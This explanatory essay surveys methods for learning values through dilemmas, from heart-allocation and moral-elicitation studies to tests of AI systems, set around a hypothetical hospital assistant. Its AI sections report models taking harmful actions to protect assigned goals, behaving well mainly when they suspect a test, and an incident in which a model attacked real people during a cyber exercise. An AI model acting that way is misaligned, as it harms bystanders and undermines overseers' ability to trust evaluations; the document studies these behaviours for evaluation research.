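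Nobody designed the current rules to serve these weights, so some of the gap was expected. A much simpler policy, which gave each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain, also came close, at 92%. The elicited weights made more difference to disadvantaged patients. The transplant rate for patients from distressed communities was 66.2% under the new policy and 60.8% under the simple one. For hard-to-match patients, the rates were 59.5% and 56.2%.

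### Letting a language model lead the conversation

The heart study could learn only what its six objectives covered, but a conversation can go beyond a fixed list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question. It then uses the transcript to predict the person's judgments on new cases. The researchers tried three kinds of question: borderline cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open questions.

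In the moral part of the study, 121 people had five minutes each to convey when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. About a quarter of them wrote a paragraph, and the rest answered GPT-4's questions. One person approved of stealing to feed a starving child but objected when the thief could afford the bread and the shop was merely closed, because breaking in would damage the shop. A questioner whose list of features covered only the thief's need and the price of the loaf would have missed this concern about damage.

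GPT-4 predicted people's moral judgments significantly better after a conversation than without any information about them, but not significantly better than when it used paragraphs they had written themselves. With only about 30 people per method, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between conversation and writing. Across the whole study, people generally found the conversations no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

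Written rules can also fail because people do not know their own rules. In another part of the study, about which email addresses look valid, one person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A borderline case can reveal such a contradiction while the person can still be asked about it.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing various characters, such as a follower of Kant. The methods that worked well on these characters generally worked well on people for email addresses and reading tastes, but not for moral questions. Several of the methods for choosing questions have been tested only on simulated respondents, so those results may not carry over to real moral dilemmas.

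GATE has the language model choose each question itself. In later guessing games by Choudhury and colleagues, this approach did worse than choosing questions by calculating their expected information gain.

### Helping people say what they mean

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, designed a conversation for people who have not yet worked out what they mean by a value. They call the method Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful". They watched recordings of an agent that moved around four small orchards, each with its own owner, and picked up apples and litter. The conversation has five steps:

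1. The system shows a few recordings of very different behaviour. The person says whether the agent was respectful in each, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether it picks up litter.
3. The person corrects the guess and considers the suggestions, and can then judge the recordings again.
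4. The system asks about the recording it is least sure how to classify.
5. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour. This is the person's own reward model.

Participants meant quite different things by respect. They used 12 features in total. One participant used a single feature, three used seven each, and only one pair used the same set.

The personal reward models reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A simpler version that used only the explanations from the first step reached 59% (p = 0.002). But several participants said their idea of respect had changed during the conversation, sometimes because of the system's suggestions, and they judged the test cases afterwards. The simpler version therefore relied on explanations that some people no longer agreed with, so part of its lower accuracy may reflect these changes of mind rather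 than poorer communication.

A second study, with nine people and dilemmas from the Moral Machine, gave a less favourable result. The conversation again beat the simpler version, by 65% to 53%, but small neural networks that learned from 30 plain choices per person reached 79%. The conversation also took longer, about 18 minutes on average, compared with about seven minutes for 30 choices at the speed people worked. In the orchard study, by contrast, networks that learned from 30 judgments per person reached only 59%.

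The most likely explanation is that the networks in the second study did not have to discover which features mattered, because Blair and colleagues gave them a list of numbers describing who was in each accident. When the networks had to learn from pictures instead, their accuracy fell to 67%. In the orchard study, the networks received only the position of everything at each moment, and had to learn that someone might care whether the agent picked up litter before eating an apple. So conversation seems most useful when the learner hasn't identified which features matter. After that, asking people to make plain choices is quicker and may be more accurate.

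### Learning from a game

Some people can't put their reasons into words until they have to act. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) used a role-playing game to draw out those reasons. Ten people in two groups played themselves in a story about an online scam. A researcher led them through eight dilemmas about digital privacy and security. In one, an elderly concierge asks for help setting up an email account when the players are in a hurry. The players recorded their decisions and reasons in a diary, and afterwards discussed how the game compared with their own lives.

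ChatGPT then used these records to write a moral profile of each player. A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a code on a flyer to get a discount. The model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. Its accuracy was 68% without instructions on how to interpret the records as an anthropologist would, and 51% when the description of the game was removed as well.

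The test had only 100 answers to predict, and if most players gave the cautious answer to most questions, a model could score well without knowing much about any individual player. The game also recorded things other than values. Other players talked one participant into sharing an email address, which the participant later regretted. Another, with a background in law enforcement, spoke confidently about online security but let the group decide the uncertain cases. The model predicted only six of that player's ten answers. The games lasted 84 and 126 minutes, which is far too long for most patients, but the assistant could borrow the idea of asking what the patient did the last time something similar happened.

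### Asking which value is wiser

The methods so far try to learn how people weigh the values they already have. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a way to find out which values people think it would be wiser to have. A language model first interviews each participant about choices they have made and what they paid attention to, then summarises the answers on a "values card".

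A card is more specific than a word like "honesty". Klingefjord's (2024) talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, describes three people who value honesty in different ways. One checks whether they can fully endorse what they are saying, another checks whether their words might suggest something stronger than they intend, and the third looks for rigorous evidence. Such differences could matter on the ward. One patient might take honesty to mean hearing about the shadow at once, while another might mind only about being misled and be content to wait for a specialist who can say what the shadow is.

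Participants then compare the cards by reading short stories, written by a language model, about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. They say whether that person has become wiser. The paper counts value A as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. A might capture what really mattered about B, or balance B properly against other values. Where enough participants agree, an arrow joins the two cards, and the arrows together form a "moral graph". An algorithm like PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, can then pick out the values that participants consider wisest in each context.

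In the first trial, which OpenAI funded according to *OpenAI x DFT*, 500 people sampled to represent the US population considered how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. *New paper on aligning AI with human values* reports that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone naming those people as experts.

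These results show that people accepted the process, but not that the cards predict what anyone would choose, which is what validation questions test. The graph also doesn't measure how much distress a patient would accept for the sake of honesty, and a patient may not share other people's idea of wisdom. But the assistant could ask one patient the same kind of question. It might describe a person who used to want every result immediately but now prefers to wait until someone can explain it, and ask whether the person has learned something. A patient who says yes reveals that they value having things explained, which the weights on honesty and distress leave out.

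### Do reasons improve predictions?

In the heart study, respondents could add a written explanation to any answer, and 13 of the 26 did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these people's answers and explanations, and had them predict the validation answers. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% correctly, and the language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%. The models did better when they also had the fitted weights, but reached 79.2% at most. Using the models only for close calls did not beat the weighted sum either.

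The 13 people each answered ten validation questions, for a total of 130 answers. The weighted sum got 107 of these right and the best language model got 103. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but no language model beat this simple formula when the questions covered only the six objectives.

The test can't show that reasons are useless. The researchers did not run the language models without the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped. The validation questions also described every option by the same six objectives, so if someone had explained that whoever has waited longest should come first, no question could have shown that this mattered to them. Reasons are most valuable when they reveal a missing feature, and this test could not measure that benefit.

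The assistant can use a person's reason to choose the next question. Suppose a patient wants to hear about the shadow tonight and explains that their daughter will phone at eight, before the specialist arrives, and they don't want to tell her they know nothing. The assistant can pose the case again without the phone call. If the answer stays the same, the patient may have offered the first explanation that came to mind. This one extra question lets the assistant check the patient's account of their own values instead of taking it on trust.

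### Averaging many people's weights

A national policy for allocating hearts needs a single set of weights, so Zilberstein and colleagues used the mean of the respondents' weights. The justification is that, if everyone counts equally, the policy that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest average score across all respondents. The estimated average is also within 0.05 of the true average if each person's estimated weights are within 0.05 of their true ones.

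But an average can hide disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a spread that wide means a few people cared a great deal about these patients and most cared little. If half the patients on the ward have an honesty weight of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, the average is 0.5. An assistant that used this average would be indifferent about whether to mention the shadow, although every patient has a clear preference. Unlike the heart policy, the assistant can treat each patient differently, so it doesn't need to compromise.

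*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* rejects averaging and voting on values for two reasons. First, people live in different circumstances, and an average loses what they know about which values work where. Second, people learn, so averaging means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". The first objection has less force for the heart policy, because everyone judged the same six objectives for the same purpose. The second is harder to dismiss, but the paper's moral graph also counts opinions when people judge which value is wiser.

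Blair and colleagues' two studies suggest when it helps to pool people's answers. In the orchard study, a network that learned from everyone's judgments scored 48%, no better than guessing, while the individual networks averaged 59%. People agreed more about the Moral Machine dilemmas, where the pooled network scored 77%, close to the individual networks' 79%. When the networks learned from pictures, the pooled network did better, scoring 77% against 67%, probably because 30 pictures from one person were too few to learn from.

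When the assistant takes its prior from earlier patients, it should therefore trust that prior most on questions where those patients mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, it should start with a wide prior and ask the new patient more questions.

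## Questioning AI systems and checking answers against conduct

An asker can also pose dilemmas to another AI system. Suppose the hospital plans to have a second system, the night line, answer patients' calls after 10 p.m. Before the assistant hands over a patient who wants to hear everything, it needs to know how the night line weighs honesty against sparing people distress. It can describe the case of the shadow and ask what the night line would tell the caller.

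### A respondent that can start afresh

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without getting tired. The asker can also open a new conversation for each question, so no answer influences the next. Becquey and colleagues suspected that their models stuck to the position implied by the first questions, and fresh conversations would prevent that.

They also let the asker measure order effects. Suppose the night line chooses to tell the caller 90% of the time when that option comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score for telling is 2.2 higher than the score for the alternative in the first order and equal to it in the second. If coming first adds a fixed amount to an option's score, that amount is 1.1. Without the order effect, telling would lead by 1.1, and the night line would choose it about 75% of the time. An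 asker that used only the first order would have estimated a lead twice as large.

Repeating a question can't remove a bias in its wording, so the asker has to vary the wording too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried five versions of each prompt on ten models. The standard deviation across versions was 9.3% of the average for scores on a values questionnaire, but only 2.5% for choices in concrete situations.

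### Fitting utilities to choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to compare outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". For each pair, they asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to get the probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

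Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about easily, so the program chose pairs as it went, concentrating on the comparisons likely to be most informative. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate results than choosing pairs at random.

From these answers, Mazeika and colleagues estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a random draw from a bell curve with its own average μ and variance σ²:

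P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability of preferring x is 84%. If each variance is 2, it falls to 69%. Unlike the basic Bradley-Terry model, this model can represent a respondent that is consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others.

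Larger models gave more coherent answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

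Utilities can reveal trade-offs that a model may deny if someone asks about them directly. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of units N of each good and fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(N) + b

with a separate *a* and *b* for each good. Two quantities with equal utility give an exchange rate. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The assistant could use the same method to find how many undisturbed nights the night line would trade for one patient hearing the truth.

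The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. A model that always answers "A" scores 50% on every pair once results from both orderings of the options are pooled, the same as a model with no preference. Examining each ordering separately before pooling lets the asker distinguish the two. More importantly, the questions are about states of the world rather than the model's own conduct. The night line might prefer a world in which patients hear the truth and still give them evasive answers itself.

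### Using dilemmas to predict risky behaviour

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked about actions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk into more than 10,000 detailed dilemmas, then sampled 3,000 of them to make the AIRiskDilemmas dataset. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results. Shutting down the other AI would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients, so the first AI must decide whether to hide the manipulation in its report.

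The LitmusValues evaluation method sorts the values behind each action into 16 classes drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a model chooses between two actions, LitmusValues counts a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other. It then ranks the values from these wins using Elo ratings, as in chess. A single choice may credit several values at once, so the ranking can separate two values only if one often appears without the other.

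Every flagship model ranked privacy first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed care in their top three, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it tenth and eleventh. The rankings also depended on who was affected. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when it concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems, while truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. An asker that wants to know how the night line treats patients should therefore put patients in its dilemmas.

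Chiu and colleagues then tested whether the values predicted risky behaviour. Within AIRiskDilemmas, actions linked to truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power. Actions linked to care were 1.69 times as likely to involve deception, perhaps because being kind sometimes means telling a white lie. But the same language model labelled both the values and the risks, and some of the labels overlap in meaning. For example, an action labelled truthful is unlikely to be labelled deceptive, regardless of which model is being tested.

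The second test is more independent because it uses HarmBench, which measures whether a model resists requests for help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons. AIRiskDilemmas does not cover these. Chiu and colleagues compared value ratings with HarmBench scores across 28 models. Models that rated privacy higher tended to be safer (rank correlation 0.51), and those that rated care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with HarmBench scores at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

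This shows that answers to dilemmas contain some information about behaviour elsewhere. The values may not cause the behaviour, though, since the same safety training could make a model both protect privacy and refuse harmful requests. Models from one family also resemble each other, so 28 models provide less evidence than 28 independent cases would. And HarmBench measures how models respond to harmful requests, which may differ from how they act on their own initiative.

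### Multiple choice and conversation

A model can choose between two written actions without having to carry out either one. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, presented at a 2026 conference, Liu, Ghate and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a method called ConflictScope. One of their scenarios resembles the night line's work. A 74-year-old nursing home resident has stage 4 pancreatic cancer but believes that medication will help. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to explain the diagnosis to her. The chatbot can recommend full disclosure, which serves honesty, or suggest ways to focus on comfort, which the researchers count as serving harmlessness.

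ConflictScope takes any list of values, generates scenarios for each pair, and keeps the ones that are realistic and involve a genuine conflict. It then tests a model on these scenarios in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of two actions. In the interactive version, the model talks to a simulated user, and the program determines from the model's reply which value it favoured. Each version produces a ranking of the values.

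Models favoured helpfulness more when talking to the simulated user than when answering multiple-choice questions, possibly because they judge a multiple-choice case from outside, while a user who wants an answer makes refusing harder. Whatever the reason, an asker that learns the night line's weights from multiple-choice questions may underestimate how readily the line gives callers what they ask for.

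Liu and colleagues also had models rate each action on a scale from forbidden through permissible to required. An asker could use these ratings to interpret a choice. If the night line rates both disclosure and comfort as permissible, choosing disclosure may be a mild preference that a caller's request could easily reverse. If it rates disclosure as required, the same choice is evidence of a much firmer commitment.

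### What models know about themselves

An AI system's answers about its values can differ from its choices in dilemmas, so asking directly, though easier, may not replace them. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions such as which of two values is more important. The resulting rankings correlated negatively with the ones from the dilemmas, at −0.12 and −0.32 respectively. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth of 16 values when asked directly, but first in their choices.

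Huang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between the values that models and people reported and the options they chose in multiple-choice questions. They wrote 15,000 questions from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, each with four options serving different values from Schwartz's ten basic values. Ten models and 47 people answered questions from this set and completed a standard values questionnaire. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, but both measures are answers to written questions, so the gap between answers and conduct could be larger or smaller.

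In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour. They used nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, a user pushes back on a correct answer, and the researchers record how often the model gives in for each academic subject. The model also predicts these rates. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates shows whether the model can tell in which subjects it gives in more often.

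| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
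| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A separate model that saw the same behavioural record also predicted better than the model that produced it (0.28 against 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies.

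Models also gave flattering answers to questions about "you". Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. If the hospital can't measure the night line's behaviour, it would do better to ask what a capable AI agent would do on such a call and treat the answer as a prior for any similar system.

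Training a model on a record of its own behaviour did not solve the problem, because the training also changed how the model behaved. The model learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

### From a choice to an action

Choosing between two options in a specific case takes less self-knowledge than predicting how often one would act a certain way. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied how well such choices predict the actions of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each, the model could either commit the harm to protect its goal or refuse and lose the goal.

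The researchers first asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A weighted sum of these scores then explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts between a goal and a harm that they had left out of the fitting. The first set of questions never compared a goal with a harm, so this is good evidence that a simple score can describe much of how the model resolves such conflicts. The researchers did not need to repeat questions to estimate probabilities, because they could read the probability the model assigned to "A" and "B" as its next word.

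Jaipersaud and Creager then had the model act on its choice by calling a tool, a command that carries out an action in a simulated environment. The model called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after a harmful choice and about 3% of the time after a refusal. But they had inserted the choices into the conversation themselves, including some the model would rarely have made, so the close match partly reflects the model's consistency with an answer it had already been given. A better test of whether a choice predicts conduct would pose the dilemma in one conversation and observe the action in another.

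The researchers also put 94 of the conflicts into stories, where a conflict had to be much more lopsided before the model chose harm. On their fitted line, a conflict that the model would resolve harmfully 99.9% of the time in a bare prompt became an even choice inside a story. The order of the conflicts, from most to least likely to end in harm, changed less (rank correlation 0.69). The form of the response and the amount the model had to discover mattered too:

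| Presentation of the same 94 conflicts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Story, answer "A" or "B" | 37.5% |
| Story, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, call a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the facts open but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the facts left to find | 2.8% |

An asker that used only the first row would underestimate how often the model calls a harmful tool, and one that used only the last row might think the model nearly harmless. But in 84% of the runs behind the last row, the model never resolved the conflict at all. Among the runs that did reach a resolution, roughly one in six was harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the harmful rate into two factors:

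harmful rate = share of runs that resolve the conflict × harmful share of those runs

Similarly, the night line might seem never to deceive callers because it seldom finds the scan results. If the hospital gave it better access to records, its conduct could change even if its values stayed the same.

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with their actions more broadly. They built 394 working software environments with 4,335 tasks, each of which puts two values in conflict without making the conflict explicit. Psychologists checked every task and its two reference solutions, one favouring each value. A language model judges an agent's whole sequence of actions against specific behaviours. When the researchers gave four models identical items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, the same model's value priorities differed strikingly between the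 two formats.

The priorities also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Dong and colleagues ran 14 models in tests covering four harnesses and found that a harness's effect varied from model to model. An asker therefore can't learn a model's values in one harness and apply a standard correction for another. The hospital is questioning the whole night line, including its instructions and tools, not just the language model inside it.

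### When the respondent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone may be testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This matters because a system may behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking. Suppose the night line is either honest with every caller, or honest when it suspects a test and evasive otherwise, and that the second kind suspects a test in a random 96% of the dilemmas it receives. The first kind always answers honestly and the second does so 96% of the time, so each honest answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind by only 1 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.04. The assistant would need 54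 honest answers in a row to multiply the odds by 9, although a single evasive answer would rule out the first kind.

AISI's figure is only a rough guide to how bad the problem is, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how consistently a system behaves whether or not it believes it is in a test. cheema reports that Anthropic, in its own audits of Mythos 5.2, linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour, both of which an asker needs to correct its weights.

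Dilemmas are especially easy to recognise as tests, because the changes that make them informative, such as balancing the two options and ruling out a third, also make them look less like ordinary requests. If the night line gives extra weight to whichever answer an examiner would approve of, the assistant will mistake this weight for a value. Swapping the order of the options does not remove the extra weight, because the approved answer stays the same. Deliberate misreporting can have the same effect.

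An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that suspicion can also lead to bad behaviour. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

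Answering correctly about harm did not reliably prevent a model from taking the harmful action. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation.

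### Whether realism helps

A common reply is that the asker should use realistic, multi-step situations so that the respondent doesn't notice a test. Agent-ValueBench partly does this by letting the agent come across the conflict itself. Its results, like ConflictScope's, show that realistic formats can reveal priorities that multiple-choice questions miss.

That doesn't show that realism prevents suspicion. The original AISI exercise involved real people on the real internet, and Mythos 5 still concluded that they were simulated. In Jaipersaud and Creager's study, the rate of harmful behavior fell as the model had more to discover, but their comparison can't separate suspicion from other causes, such as failing to find the relevant messages. Realism also makes each run less informative. If only 16% of runs resolve the conflict, the asker needs about six runs for each usable answer.

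A model's behaviour in one realistic scenario may also fail to predict its behaviour in another. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model generate new situations similar to those in their evaluations, and measured how each model behaved in them. This behaviour predicted the original results only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.14. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, for one evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents, so simulated situations can help predict what a model will do, but an asker can't assume that they will.

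It would be more useful to vary how obvious the test is and measure how the night line's answers change. The assistant could give the night line the same call as a written dilemma, as a simulated conversation, and as a simulated conversation with a notice that it is a test. If the night line is more honest after the notice, the difference is a minimum estimate of the effect of knowing it is being tested, since the night line may have suspected a test even without the notice. The hospital can then compare the assistant's predictions with records of real calls, which were not tests.

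### Whether there are stable values to learn

Using dilemmas to learn an AI system's values assumes that those values are stable enough to be worth learning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, doubt that a single profile can describe them. Their method, CFProbe, takes 12 pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's theory and presents each conflict in several ways: neutrally, from a stakeholder's point of view, under time pressure, and with wording that invites praise or criticism. They tested ten models and used GPT-4o to score the answers.

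The models' value priorities changed with the way they were questioned. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in concrete conflicts than on a questionnaire, while nine gave power and conformity lower priority. When a prompt took one side's point of view, the model's support for the corresponding value moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When explicitly told to live by one supreme value, models ranked that value first in all 20 cases tested, including those for power and pleasure.

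These results are weaker evidence against a fixed profile than they seem. A model that plays a role when instructed has shown that it follows instructions, but it may still have stable values, just as a barrister who can argue either side of a case may still have convictions. Pressure had a more regular effect. Security rose and pleasure fell in all ten models, as one would expect if the weights stayed the same and the emergency put more safety at stake. All ten models also remained neutral or favourable towards self-direction and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature), even when the wording invited an attack on these values.

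Coherence is further evidence for stable values. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested gave answers that rarely contradicted each other, and Chiu and colleagues found that value rankings changed little when models reasoned for longer. But a model could also give consistent answers by reproducing what most assistants, or most people, would say. In Huang and colleagues' study, the choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, and the models' average correlated at 0.99 with the average for people. A ranking shared this widely may mostly reflect which advice is sensible.

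A stricter test uses Blandfort and Pawar's baseline, which predicts a system's conduct from other models' behaviour. Weights that belong to a particular system should predict its conduct better than this baseline does, including in new formats and when the system doesn't suspect a test. Such weights could exist, since other models' behaviour accounted for very little of the predictable variation in some tests of whether agents follow company policies, though it accounted for nearly all the predictable variation in which academic questions a model gets right.

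Requiring perfect agreement between formats would be too strict, since people's questionnaire answers and choices correlated at only 0.41 in Huang and colleagues' study. The assistant can also work with an incomplete account of the night line's values. It can start with an estimate based on how similar systems treat callers, adjust it using the night line's own conduct on calls, and use dilemmas for conflicts that have not yet come up on those calls. When the hospital changes the night line's model, instructions or tools, the assistant should test its estimates again.

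## Testing whether people's answers reflect stable values

People's answers need the same scrutiny. A patient who asks on Monday to hear bad news at once may ask on Wednesday to wait until morning. The assistant then has to work out whether the patient made a mistake, found the options almost equally good, followed a rule that weights can't express, or changed their mind.

### How often people change their answers

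*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people answered the same kidney comparisons in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In controversial cases, people changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average. Answers changed more often when people took longer to decide and when they found the case difficult. The rate also varied widely between people, some of whom hardly changed their answers.

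These rates are how often a person departs from their usual choice. Two answers from the same person to the same question disagree more often than this. If each answer departs from the usual choice with probability e, independently of the others, two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10% and 30% when e is 18%.

Each of these studies had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger one, *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions. In each session, participants made 60 comparisons between two patients, each described by eight features. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features shuffled and the patients' sides varied so that people wouldn't recognise them. Answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were steadiest when seven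 features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. People who took more features into account were less consistent. About a thousand others dropped out or failed attention checks, and their answers may well have been less steady.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12). About 150 people were less stable than the median both in their repeated answers and in their models. A standard preference model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people's choices than for those of the most stable group.

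Contrived dilemmas don't seem to be why people's moral judgments change. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) finds no evidence that judgments change because sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person saves several, are unusually hard. It also finds no evidence for two other explanations. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments of sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. The assistant therefore can't count on milder dilemmas to produce more stable answers.

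### Order and framing

Some changes in people's answers come from how the asker presents the question. In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. People approve less of pulling the lever if they have just considered the push, but the order affects their view of the push much less.

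People also approve more of pushing the man in the footbridge case when they read it in a foreign language, by about half a standard deviation on average, but language has little or no effect in the lever case. A hospital should consider this effect when its patients answer in a second language.

People can even reverse their ranking of two actions depending on whether they judge them separately or together. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* tested this in six studies with 719 people. One action was killing a person directly to save many others, and the other was killing a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together.

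In a dilemma, the patient compares "tell me tonight" with "wait until morning", but they will experience only one of them. The assistant could describe each reply separately, on different days, and ask the patient how acceptable it would be. If the patient rates waiting higher but chooses telling in the direct comparison, that choice is a poor guide to how they will feel about the reply they get.

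### Hypothetical and real choices

Even perfectly steady answers could fail to predict what the respondent would do. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* describes an experiment in which just under 200 people answered hypothetical dilemmas, then came to a laboratory two weeks later. They saw one cage with five mice and another with one. In 20 seconds, a machine would give the five mice a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. The original paper, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, reports that their answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that people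 who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to choose to do nothing as people who faced it.

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two later studies in which 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a real shock, painful but safe, or redirect it to a third. This time, hypothetical answers moderately predicted real choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The smaller study with mice could easily have failed to detect such a weak link.

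People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can predict their choices years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley cases four to five years earlier. This time the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and some of the choices decided who was paid. The old answers were statistically significant predictors of the new choices, so something about these people had stayed the same. Significance alone doesn't mean that the predictions were accurate, though, because the study was large enough to detect even a small effect.

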